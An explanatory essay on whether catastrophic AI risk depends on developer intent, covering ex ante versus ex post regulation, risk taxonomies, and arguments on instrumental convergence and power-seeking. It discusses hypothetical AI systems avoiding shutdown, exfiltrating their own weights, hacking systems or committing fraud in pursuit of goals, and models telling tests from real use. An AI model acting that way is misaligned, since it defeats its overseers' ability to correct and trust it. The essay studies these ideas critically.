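# Developer intent and catastrophic AI risk, and regulation before or after harm

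## The question and the distinctions it needs

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes, or helps someone to cause, harm on the scale of mass death or damage too large for any company to compensate. Most of the discussion concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, and their developers, the organisations that train them. Lawmakers, companies and researchers disagree about where the danger comes from. If it comes from people with bad aims, the law can treat AI much as it treats other tools of crime, by forbidding and punishing the harmful conduct and leaving the toolmaker mostly alone. But rules aimed at wrongdoers would miss part of the problem if the danger comes from the technology, because it would remain even if every developer meant well.

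Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and so has a stake in the outcome, argues for policing how people use AI. In *Regulate AI Use Not AI Development*, it objects that rules about how engineers build a model don't change whether a criminal is liable for using AI to commit fraud or share intimate images without consent, and that such rules would mainly burden small companies. The White House took a similar position in the legislative framework it put to Congress in March 2026. According to PBS's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, the framework would stop states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers when a third party breaks the law with their product.

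Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the opposite view. A review in Lawfare quotes their 2025 warning that if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like present techniques, everyone on Earth will die. In that forecast, the builder's character makes no difference. Someone who rejects the forecast can still doubt that bad people are the whole problem. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers into four sources and labels only malicious use as intentional. The others are competition that pushes developers to cut corners, accidents inside organisations, and AI systems that escape human control.

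*White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that in September the US administration still preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. By early December, three serious frontier AI bills were before Congress, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Whether such powers make sense depends partly on how developers make these models, because that determines how much a developer's good intentions can guarantee.

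### Training instead of programming

Ordinary software does what a programmer wrote. If a food delivery app lets customers tip the driver, somebody coded that feature. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, used this example in 2025 to contrast ordinary software with generative AI. When a generative AI system summarises a financial document, he wrote, nobody knows at a precise level why it picks one word over another. He compared making such a system to growing a plant, where the grower sets the conditions and the inner structure emerges.

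The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than a hundred independent experts, describes the process in more detail. A model is a network of connected processing units, and each connection has a strength, called a weight. During pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. Whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve its performance. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is unrefined. The developer then refines the model in post-training, which may involve further training on chosen examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of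 dollars.

Engineers choose the training data and decide what to reward, and the algorithm finds weights that score well. No engineer writes the rule by which the finished model will answer a question, so the developer's intent shapes the model only indirectly. Suppose the developer wants truthful answers and rewards the ones that human raters approve. A convincing falsehood can then earn the same reward as the truth. Training will strengthen whatever produced the falsehood, which could result in a model that misleads people even though nobody wanted one.

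Examining a model's inner workings and testing it both help developers find and correct problems, and developers do a great deal of testing. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood, and that results in tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will perform in real conditions. It adds that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which could let a dangerous ability go unnoticed.

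Most gaps between what developers want and what they get are mundane, such as an invented fact or flawed code. Participants in the debate agree that training can produce unwanted behaviour, but these ordinary failures do not by themselves establish the much larger claim that it can produce catastrophic behaviour.

### The stages of a model's life

Arguments about "regulating development" often run together several stages at which a developer, or someone else, can do quite different things with a model.

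Training covers the work from collecting data to the last round of post-training. A model can already act during this stage, since reinforcement learning rewards it based on what it does. If the developer has given it tools or a network connection, those actions can have effects outside the training environment.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation, either before public release or without one. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish it from development because the model is already performing tasks and generating value, though only for the company that made it. Employees may use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model write to experimental code or launch training runs, which no customer's chatbot would be permitted to do. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What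 Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, observe that developers increasingly use their highly capable models for AI research, with little outside oversight. It is hard to tell from outside how far this has gone, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal deployment, notes a significant information gap about how companies organise it.

Public deployment makes a system available to customers, usually through a website or an application programming interface, which lets other software send requests to the model. The system normally includes more than the model. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components, and such a system may also have filters that block harmful requests. The developer still runs the model on computers it controls, so it can watch for abuse, change the safeguards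 or withdraw the product.

A developer gives up that control when it publishes a model's weights, the learned parameters, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run or alter the model. Such releases benefit research and organisations with modest resources, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges. The report also notes that nobody can recall the weights, and that users can remove safeguards more easily and run the model where no one monitors it. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw after release can warn people, but it cannot fix the copies they already have.

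The next stage is downstream adaptation, in which another organisation, the downstream developer, adapts the model to its own purpose. It might train a general model further on radiological images, or build a customer service assistant on top of it. Adaptation can require little data. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. The last stage is use, when a person or business applies the system to a task.

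The order is only approximate. Developers use what they learn from deployment in further training, and a model used inside the company may help build its successor. Some models never leave the company, and many never have their weights published. Kwon and Casper argue that AI law has inherited assumptions from the regulation of ordinary products, where development ends before deployment begins, the risk comes from outside users, and duties start when the product reaches the market. They cite the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 federal bill that would direct evaluators to look for loss of control over AI systems but has no means of enforcement against a system while it stays inside the company.

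### Stage and timing

Legal writers call regulation ex ante if it binds before any harm occurs, such as a licence requirement or a duty to test. Ex post regulation imposes consequences after harm has occurred, chiefly penalties and civil liability (an obligation to compensate the victim). Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Mapping AI Policy* that liability has features of both. A company that expects to pay compensation has a reason to be careful before anyone is harmed. Liability still counts as ex post because no one has to pay until harm has occurred.

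Whether regulation acts before or after harm is a separate question from which stage it covers, although people commonly treat "development" and "ex ante" as synonyms. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* does this: "Regulating development is a bank shot; regulating harm aims straight at the target." (A bank shot in billiards reaches its target off the cushion.) The quote compares a stage, development, with a time, after harm, when the alternative to regulating development is regulating some later stage and the alternative to acting after harm is acting before it. Someone could accept the firm's whole complaint about audits and impact assessments, which are ex ante duties, and still want developers to pay for harm that their models cause during training.

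Four simple rules show how the two dimensions combine.

| | Before harm (ex ante) | After harm (ex post) |
|---|---|---|
| **Development** (training and internal deployment) | A licence to train | Liability for harm during training |
| **Deployment** (release, adaptation and use) | A duty to test before release | Liability for harm in use |

A licence to train would require the developer to get permission before training starts. A duty to test before release also takes effect before any harm, but it lets the developer train the model and perhaps use it in-house for months. The difference matters a good deal if the danger can arise before release.

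Liability for harm during training is the least familiar of the four, since products rarely injure strangers before they go on sale. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, have intensified a European debate over who is responsible for harm during testing and before commercial deployment. The European Union withdrew its proposal for an AI Liability Directive.

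Most people's intuitions about products begin with liability for harm in use. The defendant could be the user, the business that deployed the system or the developer, and neither stage nor timing settles which. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan proposed a CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

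Actual bills often combine several of these rules, so a reader learns little from classifying them as for or against regulating development. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the draft SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before internal or external deployment, a check before harm in both cases. It would also let a federal body limit the inputs to frontier development, which would have nearly the same effect as a training licence. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The rival MONITOR Act also requires approval, but attaches it to release.

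Regulating before harm, at any stage, requires the regulator to predict what will go wrong, and because AI has so many uses, the regulator may predict badly or forbid too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma": governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, and may leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. Curl and Rozenshtein think prevention is more valuable when harm is hard to reverse or arrives too fast for anyone to respond, and they expect a workable regime to need rules that apply before harm as well as rules that apply after it. So someone who is sure that the danger originates in development still has to decide when regulation should apply, and justify that decision.

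### The central argument

The case for regulating AI development before harm, whoever the developer is, has to supply that reason along with the others. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Dangerous behaviour can arise in an AI system without anyone intending it.
2. Selecting well-meaning builders therefore does not remove the risk.
3. Some of the resulting harm can occur before deployment, or can be too large or too irreversible to remedy afterwards.
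4. Law must therefore act on development, before harm occurs, whoever the developer is.

Each step needs a test of its own, the inferences as much as the claims of fact.

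## What it means for risk to depend on intent

The first step of that argument concerns harm that nobody intends, while the second concerns only the intentions of the builders. The aims of the developer, the downstream developer and the user can all affect whether harm occurs. Suppose a laboratory wants to sell a helpful assistant, a hospital adapts it to answer patients' questions, and a patient's relative uses it to plan a poisoning. The relative intended harm, but the laboratory and the hospital did not.

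Many researchers also speak of what an AI system intends. They usually mean that its behaviour steers towards some outcome, and that it finds another route when the first one fails. A chess program intends to win in this sense, whether or not it is conscious. A system can therefore steer towards a harm that no person involved intended.

In much of the public argument, people switch between talking about users and developers without saying so. Andreessen Horowitz's proposal to police wrongdoing is aimed mostly at users, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about developers. It could be true both that malicious users cause most of the harm and that a developer's good character gives little protection, so evidence for one claim is not evidence against the other.

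### Four readings of "depends on"

The phrase "depends on" is also ambiguous. The claim that catastrophic risk depends on intent might mean that bad intent is necessary, so the probability of catastrophe is zero if nobody wants to do harm. It might mean that bad intent is sufficient, so the probability is one if somebody does. A weaker claim is that bad intent raises a probability that is already above zero. Or intent might change only the kind of catastrophe and not its likelihood, with malicious people causing an attack or a seizure of power and well-meaning people building a system they could not control.

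Hardly anyone thinks bad intent is enough to cause a catastrophe, since most people who would like to kill on a large scale have no means of doing it. More plausibly, one malicious person may be enough once anyone can run a sufficiently capable model. This is one reason the release of model weights worries people who are relaxed about chatbots.

The case for regulating use alone holds only if catastrophe requires bad intent, or if the risk without it is too small to justify the cost of prevention. The objection that regulation burdens small companies is about cost, so it is decisive only if that remaining risk is small. The case for leaving frontier development to trusted companies or friendly governments depends on a different claim, that bad intent makes catastrophe much more likely. Otherwise, choosing the right developer would do little to reduce the risk.

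The argument for regulating every developer requires only that catastrophe can happen without bad intent and that the chance of this is too large to ignore. Someone who accepts it can still believe that malicious developers are more dangerous, just as we require kind people to take driving tests while believing that kindness affects how safely people drive. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires the much stronger claim that a developer's intent has almost no effect on the probability of catastrophe, at least for superintelligence.

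How much intent matters depends partly on how well developers can control what they build. Rob Bensinger argued this in a discussion under a post by the AI researcher David Krueger, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, such as the risk of human extinction.) If someone tries to use AI to become a dictator but cannot make the system pursue their ends, Bensinger wrote, the result should be classed as an accident, because what they wanted doesn't matter if they can't achieve it. As developers get better at making systems follow instructions, the outcome depends more on who gives them, so a judgment about how much intent matters may be right for one generation of systems but wrong for the next.

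### Sorting risks by who intended or knew what

Researchers have tried several ways to sort AI risks by the aims and knowledge behind them. By 2019 they usually divided the risks into misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) described misuse as the unethical use of AI, most clearly with malicious motives, and accidents as harm from systems that behave in unintended ways. They objected that both labels draw attention to the last step before the harm and to a single person who could have behaved better, such as a criminal who might have been stopped or an engineer who might have been more careful. They argued that in many situations changing one person's behaviour would leave the risk about the same, and they called this third perspective structural.

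Their historical illustration was the European railway system before the First World War. According to a prominent but contested interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn defensive decisions into a general war. The trains worked as designed and nobody misused them. AI might have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence if it helped states find each other's submarines and mobile missiles. A government that feared losing its weapons might strike first in a crisis, even if its motives were defensive. If that scenario is realistic, AI could contribute to a catastrophe without bad intent or a malfunction.

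*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies risks by accountability. It uses a fault tree, a method borrowed from safety engineering, to sort every case through yes-or-no questions. The first question is whether a unified group is primarily accountable for the technology. If not, responsibility is diffuse, as in the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. If there is such a group, the next questions concern what its members expected. Harm is "bigger than expected" if the creators foresaw no major effect on society, and "worse than expected" if they foresaw a major effect but no substantial risk. If they expected a substantial risk but did not intend harm, the case is one of "willful indifference". Cases of intended harm are divided into those caused by criminals and those caused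 by states.

Unlike the older division, that scheme includes a category for people who know they are causing harm and continue anyway. In Critch and Russell's story illustrating this category, a company's automated testing system discovers that it can attract users by getting them to create problems for one another. Some employees complain, but the company never finds it convenient to change a profitable strategy. An outside audit is then inconclusive because the system is too opaque to analyse.

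Google DeepMind, a frontier developer, published the risk categories now most widely used in technical work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four areas of risk. In misuse, the user "intentionally instructs the AI system" to do harm that the developer does not want, as when a hacker gets help attacking critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the AI system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer", as when it gives a convincing answer that it knows to be wrong. In mistakes, the system "produces a short sequence of outputs that directly cause harm" without knowing that they will have harmful consequences the developer did not intend. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks are harms that arise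 from interactions between several people, organisations or AI systems, and that no change to one person's conduct, or to one system's alignment or safety controls, would have prevented.

| | User | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misuse** | Intends the harm | Carries out the instruction | Does not intend the harm |
| **Misalignment** | Need not intend the harm | Knows it is causing harm the developer does not intend | Does not intend the harm |
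| **Mistakes** | Need not intend the harm | Does not know its outputs will cause the harm | Does not intend the harm |
| **Structural risks** | Not solely at fault | Not solely at fault | Not solely at fault |

The boundary between misalignment and mistakes depends on the word "know", which Shah and colleagues use very broadly. Their sense covers a model that has acquired an "instinctive" bias in training, and one that training has taught to believe sincerely that some harmful action is good, so a system can be misaligned without hiding anything. A narrower sense would make many of these cases mistakes, which Shah and colleagues set aside, arguing that ordinary testing and safety engineering make severe harm from mistakes much less likely.

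The four areas are meant to group risks that call for similar countermeasures, and Shah and colleagues say that the areas overlap and leave things out. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy its own weights out of the company, which would be both misalignment and misuse. A leading developer's planning for severe harm that neither it nor its users want is significant, although it doesn't show how likely the harm is.

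Misuse, misalignment and mistakes are all defined as departures from the developer's intent, so none of them covers a system that does harm because its developer built it to. This further gap matters more to lawmakers than to engineers. The omission is natural in a company's plan for its own conduct, but a legislature cannot assume that every developer is benign, so Critch and Russell's categories for criminals and states are more useful to it here.

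### What the counts measure

The closest thing to a count of how much AI risk comes from bad intent is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks that researchers have extracted from published frameworks. It codes each risk in three ways. "Entity" records whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, "intent" whether the harm is an expected or unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal, and "timing" whether it occurs before or after deployment. Each code also has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases.

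*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gives current figures for 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Of the 1,480 risks that could be coded, 35% were intentional and 35% unintentional. AI systems caused 42% and humans 38%. Only 13% arose before deployment, against 62% after it. The results were almost the same in the April 2025 update, which the law firm Burges Salmon summarised in *MIT living AI Risk Repository*. In that update, 34% of risks were intentional, 35% unintentional and 31% unspecified, and the timing figures were identical. Burges Salmon also reproduced a breakdown by cause, intent and timing together. The two largest groups were harms that humans caused intentionally after deployment, at 18% of the total, and harms that AI systems caused unintentionally after deployment, at 15%.

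These are percentages of entries in documents. If ten frameworks list deepfakes and one lists an engineered pandemic, deepfakes count ten times as much. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture likelihood or severity, so the tie between intentional and unintentional risks shows only that writers mention both about equally often. Similarly, the 13% figure does not mean that development contributes an eighth of the danger. They also caution that too much attention to risks after deployment may lead people to overlook threats from development.

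MIT also runs a tracker that applies the same codes to reported incidents. An earlier version, MIT's *Risk Classification Overview*, classed 51% of incidents as intentional and 2% as pre-deployment. The current MIT page gives "about half" and 2%. The AI Incident Database, which supplies the reports, has a separate automatic classification on its website, with more unintentional incidents (560) than intentional ones (416). The difference may partly reflect when each count was made, since MIT finds that the intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

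Most of the increase was fraud. In the earlier version of the tracker, malicious actors accounted for 35% of all incidents and 57% of those from 2025. Of the 426 incidents attributed to malicious actors, 329 involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Using a cloned voice to cheat someone out of their savings is a serious wrong, but we can infer little from a thousand such cases about the chance of a catastrophe, whether deliberate or not. MIT also warns that a language model assigns the labels and that the sample is biased because people submit reports voluntarily.

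In the AI Incident Database, deployment means use by end users and not just by developers, so an incident during internal deployment should count as pre-deployment. Outsiders seldom hear about those incidents. The 2% figure may be low because little goes wrong inside companies, or because little of what goes wrong there becomes public, and the tracker's data do not show which.

### Cases that resist sorting

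A careful laboratory might test its model thoroughly and guard the weights, only for criminals to steal them and use them in a cyberattack. This is clearly misuse under DeepMind's categories, and Shah and colleagues recommend security against theft as one of the countermeasures. Critch and Russell's tree fits this case less well because its questions are only about the creators. If the laboratory trusted its security, it might not have expected a substantial risk, so the harm would be "worse than expected". If it had openly warned of the danger, the harm would fall under "willful indifference", whatever precautions it had taken.

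Bad intent was necessary in this case, but it was the thieves' intent. The laboratory's good intentions did not stop them, though better security might have. A supporter of regulating use can fairly reply that the law should prosecute the thieves. But they may have taken the model before its release, and a law that dealt only with products and their users would not have covered how well the laboratory protected it.

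In the next case, nobody sets out to commit a crime. A user tells an AI agent to set up a profitable business, and the agent finds that sending false invoices makes more money than honest trade. The user wanted money and the developer wanted a lawful assistant. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), DeepMind's blog post about its categories, gives a smaller example in which someone asks a system to book cinema tickets and it hacks into the ticketing system to get seats that are already occupied. The blog post calls this misalignment because the system pursues a goal that differs from human intentions. Under the full paper's stricter definition, a case counts as misalignment only if the agent knew that it was causing harm the developer did not intend.

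If the agent did know, the fraud is misalignment. If it did not, the fraud would seem to be a mistake, but mistakes involve a short sequence of outputs and a business may run for months. Under MIT's code for intent, the fraud could be classed as either intentional or unintentional, because false invoices are an expected outcome of the agent's pursuit of profit but an unexpected outcome of the user's. One way around this problem is to describe each risk along seven dimensions, as Chin (2025) does in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. Intent is one dimension. Whether a human or an AI system causes the harm is another, and whether the system succeeds at something unwanted or fails at something wanted is a third. The fraud is then unintended by any person, caused by an AI system, and a case of the system succeeding at something unwanted. This describes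 the case better than a single label does, but it doesn't settle who should compensate the victims.

When one company adapts another's model, the resulting system has two developers, whereas Shah and colleagues' definitions refer to "the developer". Suppose a company adjusts a model to stop it refusing customers' harmless requests, and unknowingly also weakens its refusal of dangerous ones. Both the company and the original developer meant well. If a customer then obtains instructions for making a poison, the customer has misused the system, but calling the harm misuse leaves out the company's part. The harm isn't structural either, because one change in the company's behaviour would have prevented it. Critch and Russell remark that there may be no well-defined "creator's intent" when several AI systems with different objectives are involved, and a chain of developers raises a similar difficulty.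 It would be more useful to know whether the original developer had warned that adaptation could weaken the safeguards, and whether the company had tested them again afterwards.

The hardest case is the developer that foresees danger and proceeds. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss a small-scale example, in which an Uber self-driving car struck and killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. None of them wanted anyone to die, but "accident" does not describe the death well, because they had switched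 off the safety device on purpose.

Krueger thinks that most existential risk from AI is of this sort. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, he writes, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of it in return for a large personal benefit. He thinks the word "accident" excuses developers too easily, and "misuse" suggests a supervillain. Several people disagreed in the replies. Steven Byrnes wanted to keep distinguishing disasters that the people who turned on the system wanted from those they didn't, because newcomers tend to assume that all talk of AI catastrophe is about disasters someone wanted. Rohin Shah, later the first author of DeepMind's paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. The distinction these replies defend is real, but people can still be to blame for a disaster that nobody wanted.

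The categories mostly fail to account for reckless developers. Suppose a company releases a new model that it believes has a one-in-ten chance of escaping its control, and the model does escape. DeepMind's scheme classes the result as misalignment if the system knowingly acted against the company's wishes, which describes the system accurately but leaves out the company's conduct. MIT defines "intentional" by whether an outcome was expected, so the classification would depend on how likely the company thought the disaster was. Chin allows only "intentional" and "unintentional". "Willful indifference" comes closest to describing recklessness, but as the case of the stolen model showed, it can also include a developer that worries a great deal and does its best.

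Recklessness differs from malice because the reckless person has no use for the harm. A poisoner fails if nobody gets hurt, but the company in the example still gets everything it wanted. The company isn't innocent either, because it knew about the danger and chose to expose other people to it. Foresight alone doesn't make someone reckless. Surgeons know that patients sometimes die, and whether they are reckless depends on whether they took the available precautions, whether the patient agreed, and whether the likely benefit justified the risk. A developer that goes ahead because a less careful rival would otherwise get there first is offering this kind of justification. Even if the developer is sincere, testing that justification requires facts about the rival and the precautions.

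If developer intent means what developers want, and not how much care they take, a reckless developer can have good intentions. A regulator that vetted companies only for their motives would approve such a developer. It is therefore fairly easy to show that well-meaning developers can be dangerous, but harder to show this of well-meaning developers who are also careful.

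## The argument that well-meaning builders can produce dangerous systems

The theoretical argument that well-meaning developers could build something dangerous predates today's AI systems. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that a system with a harmless goal can still do harm unless its designers take care to prevent it. His example was a chess robot, whose builders may have wanted only a good opponent. As Omohundro (2016) explained in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, a robot with the goal of playing good chess has a reason to stop people from turning it off, because it can't play once it is off.

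The chess robot has the goal its builders chose, but later versions of the argument explain how a system could acquire a goal that nobody chose. Training rewards a measurable proxy for what the developer wants, so a system can learn a goal that matches the developer's wishes during training but departs from them elsewhere. Many different goals would give the system reasons to gather resources, keep running and avoid interference. If it is capable enough, it can act on those reasons even when people try to stop it. None of these steps requires a malicious builder, but critics dispute each one.

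### How a system could acquire the wrong goal

Reward misspecification occurs when a developer rewards a stand-in for what it wants, such as raters' approval instead of truth. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a critique of the argument, Thorstad (2026) describes a system that researchers trained to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. They rewarded it according to how high the top of the red brick was when the system let go. It learned to score well by turning the red brick on its end and letting it fall, without stacking the bricks.

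A system can also learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct, a problem called goal misgeneralisation. In another of Thorstad's examples, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it learned collecting keys as a goal too. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. The reward already matched what the researchers wanted, so a better one would not have helped. They would have had to train the agent in a wider range of places.

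In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio compares misspecified rewards to the way society directs companies. People want companies to supply useful things without doing harm, but that is hard to turn into an instruction, so society tells them to make a profit within the law. Some companies then pollute because the fine costs less than they gain, or lobby to change the law. Bengio thinks more powerful companies find more of these loopholes, and he expects the same of AI. Even a slight misalignment could do great damage if the system were much more powerful than the people around it.

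Thorstad accepts that both kinds of error occur and may escape detection, but he doubts that they will be large enough to cause a catastrophe. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but no cause for worry. A catastrophe would require a system that sees far too little wrong with disempowering humanity, or one that values something else so highly that enough of it would outweigh the loss. He writes that no known case of misgeneralisation comes close to this, and that many of the examples involve very simple systems. Bengio's point about power partly answers this, since it means a small error can cause a large harm. But it doesn't show that ordinary training errors would leave a system willing to disempower humanity.

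### Common means to different ends

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be. A final goal is one that the agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a superintelligent system's only final goal might be to calculate the decimals of pi. If the thesis is right, we can't assume that a sufficiently intelligent system would be kind. But the thesis concerns only what is possible. Bostrom allows that deliberate effort might produce a superintelligence that values human welfare, though he thinks the pi calculator would probably be easier to build.

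Bostrom argues that an agent could be extremely good at prediction and planning without having the kind of rationality that would lead it to recognise moral truths and act on them. Those abilities would make it dangerous. So even if a fully rational agent would act morally, as someone might object, that would offer little protection.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some things help with almost any final goal, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Many later writers group these together as power. An AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi could find more digits with more computers, and would find none if people dismantled it. It might cooperate with people while that helped the calculation, then destroy them once it expected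 to find more digits by doing so.

This thesis combines two claims, that certain things would be useful to have and that agents will probably pursue them. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time and he might fail. A system whose only goal is to bring you milk as soon as possible has no reason to develop advanced technology first, because that would delay the milk. Thorstad adds that agents can have several goals at once. He could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without destroying all their competitors.

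The argument therefore has to establish that an AI system would go as far as disempowering humanity to gain power. It is not enough to show that power is useful, or even that AI systems would seek some of it.

Other philosophers question the details of the thesis. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that it needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the claim that rational agents tend to protect their goals, arguing that giving up a goal is not in itself a mistake about means and ends. If that is right, goal preservation does not belong on Bostrom's list, but the chess robot still has a reason to stay switched on for as long as it wants to play chess.

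### A toy case

An agent can prefer to stay on even if nobody designed it to. Suppose an agent can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. We know nothing about its goals, so we draw a value for each of the four outcomes independently from the same distribution, such as a random number between 0 and 1. The agent knows the values and picks the outcome with the highest one. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest value, so staying on is best in three cases out of four. If staying on led to 99 outcomes instead of three, it would be best in 99 cases out of 100.

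We can get the same result without drawing anything at random. Any four different values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 orders, and being off gets the highest value in only six of them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved theorems of this kind for Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves from state to state and receives a reward in each. Roughly, if the options that follow one choice include a copy of the options that follow another, then at least as many orderings of the rewards favour the first choice as favour the second.

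A related result applies to the video game Pac-Man. The game ends when a ghost catches the player, whereas staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. For an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, most ways of assigning rewards therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's own scoring.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

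POWER = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of (V − R)

V is the total reward the agent can get from the state if it acts as well as possible. R is the reward for already being in the state, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count compared with present ones, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. In the toy case, suppose the agent stays forever in whatever outcome it chooses. Being off then has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number between 0 and 1. Staying on has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers.

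This proves that an agent can have a reason to avoid being switched off even if it has no survival instinct and its builder meant no harm. It falls far short of proving that AI systems will seize power. The toy agent chooses perfectly, loses nothing by staying on and doesn't have to hurt anyone to do so. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal and that their theorems do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

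The result also depends on counting "off" as a single outcome. Thorstad imagines replacing it with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland had nine states and there were still three outcomes outside it, an agent with random values would enter Dreamland three times in four. If this kind of counting predicts what real agents will do, developers could make them safe by teaching them about Dreamland. A clever agent might instead value all the ways of counting sheep about equally, because they are so similar. But then we can predict little from the number of outcomes about what the agent will choose, including whether it will avoid shutdown.

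Using a different model, Gallow finds that agents with random desires would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that lead to further choices and, in many decisions, keeping their desires, but would have no general bias towards survival or gathering resources. To show that wanting more choices is different from wanting to survive, he describes an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing can lead to more choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play.

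In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the most sympathetic of the recent philosophical treatments, Tarsney (2025) concludes that there is some truth in the idea that power helps with most goals, but that the idea may not be much use for predicting behaviour. An agent's goals can affect which of two options gives it more power. Predictions are easier when the agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome is useful whatever its goal. The idea is therefore most useful for predicting the behaviour of systems much more powerful than any observed so far.

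### Trained goals and random ones

The toy case draws the agent's values at random, which assumes that its developer had no influence over them. The result therefore cannot show that a developer's influence makes no difference. Turner and colleagues point out that, in practice, designers usually try to specify a good reward. Gallow considers it a fair concern that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want any one of the countless alternatives, but he sets the concern aside to give the argument its best chance.

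Thorstad makes this objection with the example of an old lady crossing the street. He gives helping her a value of 1 and robbing her a value of −100. Someone could swap the two numbers on paper, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become a person who values robbery. Adding blackmail and murder to the list gives him more bad options without making him much more likely to choose one. He thinks an imperfectly trained superintelligent system could likewise learn that letting people switch it off is better than disempowering them.

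Suppose a developer in the toy case can fix the value of being off at 0.9, while the other three values are still random numbers between 0 and 1. Staying on is now best only if at least one of the three is above 0.9. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, down from 75%, so even imperfect control makes a large difference here. But if staying on led to 30 outcomes, the chance would be about 96%.

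Whether extra options undo the developer's work in this way depends on whether the options' values are independent of each other. A system that had learned to care about people would give a low value to every option that harmed them, however many there were. If it had instead learned a list of forbidden acts, each new ability might give it a harmful option that wasn't on the list. Thorstad expects something like the first case. We can't determine from the arithmetic which case is more realistic, because that depends on what training teaches.

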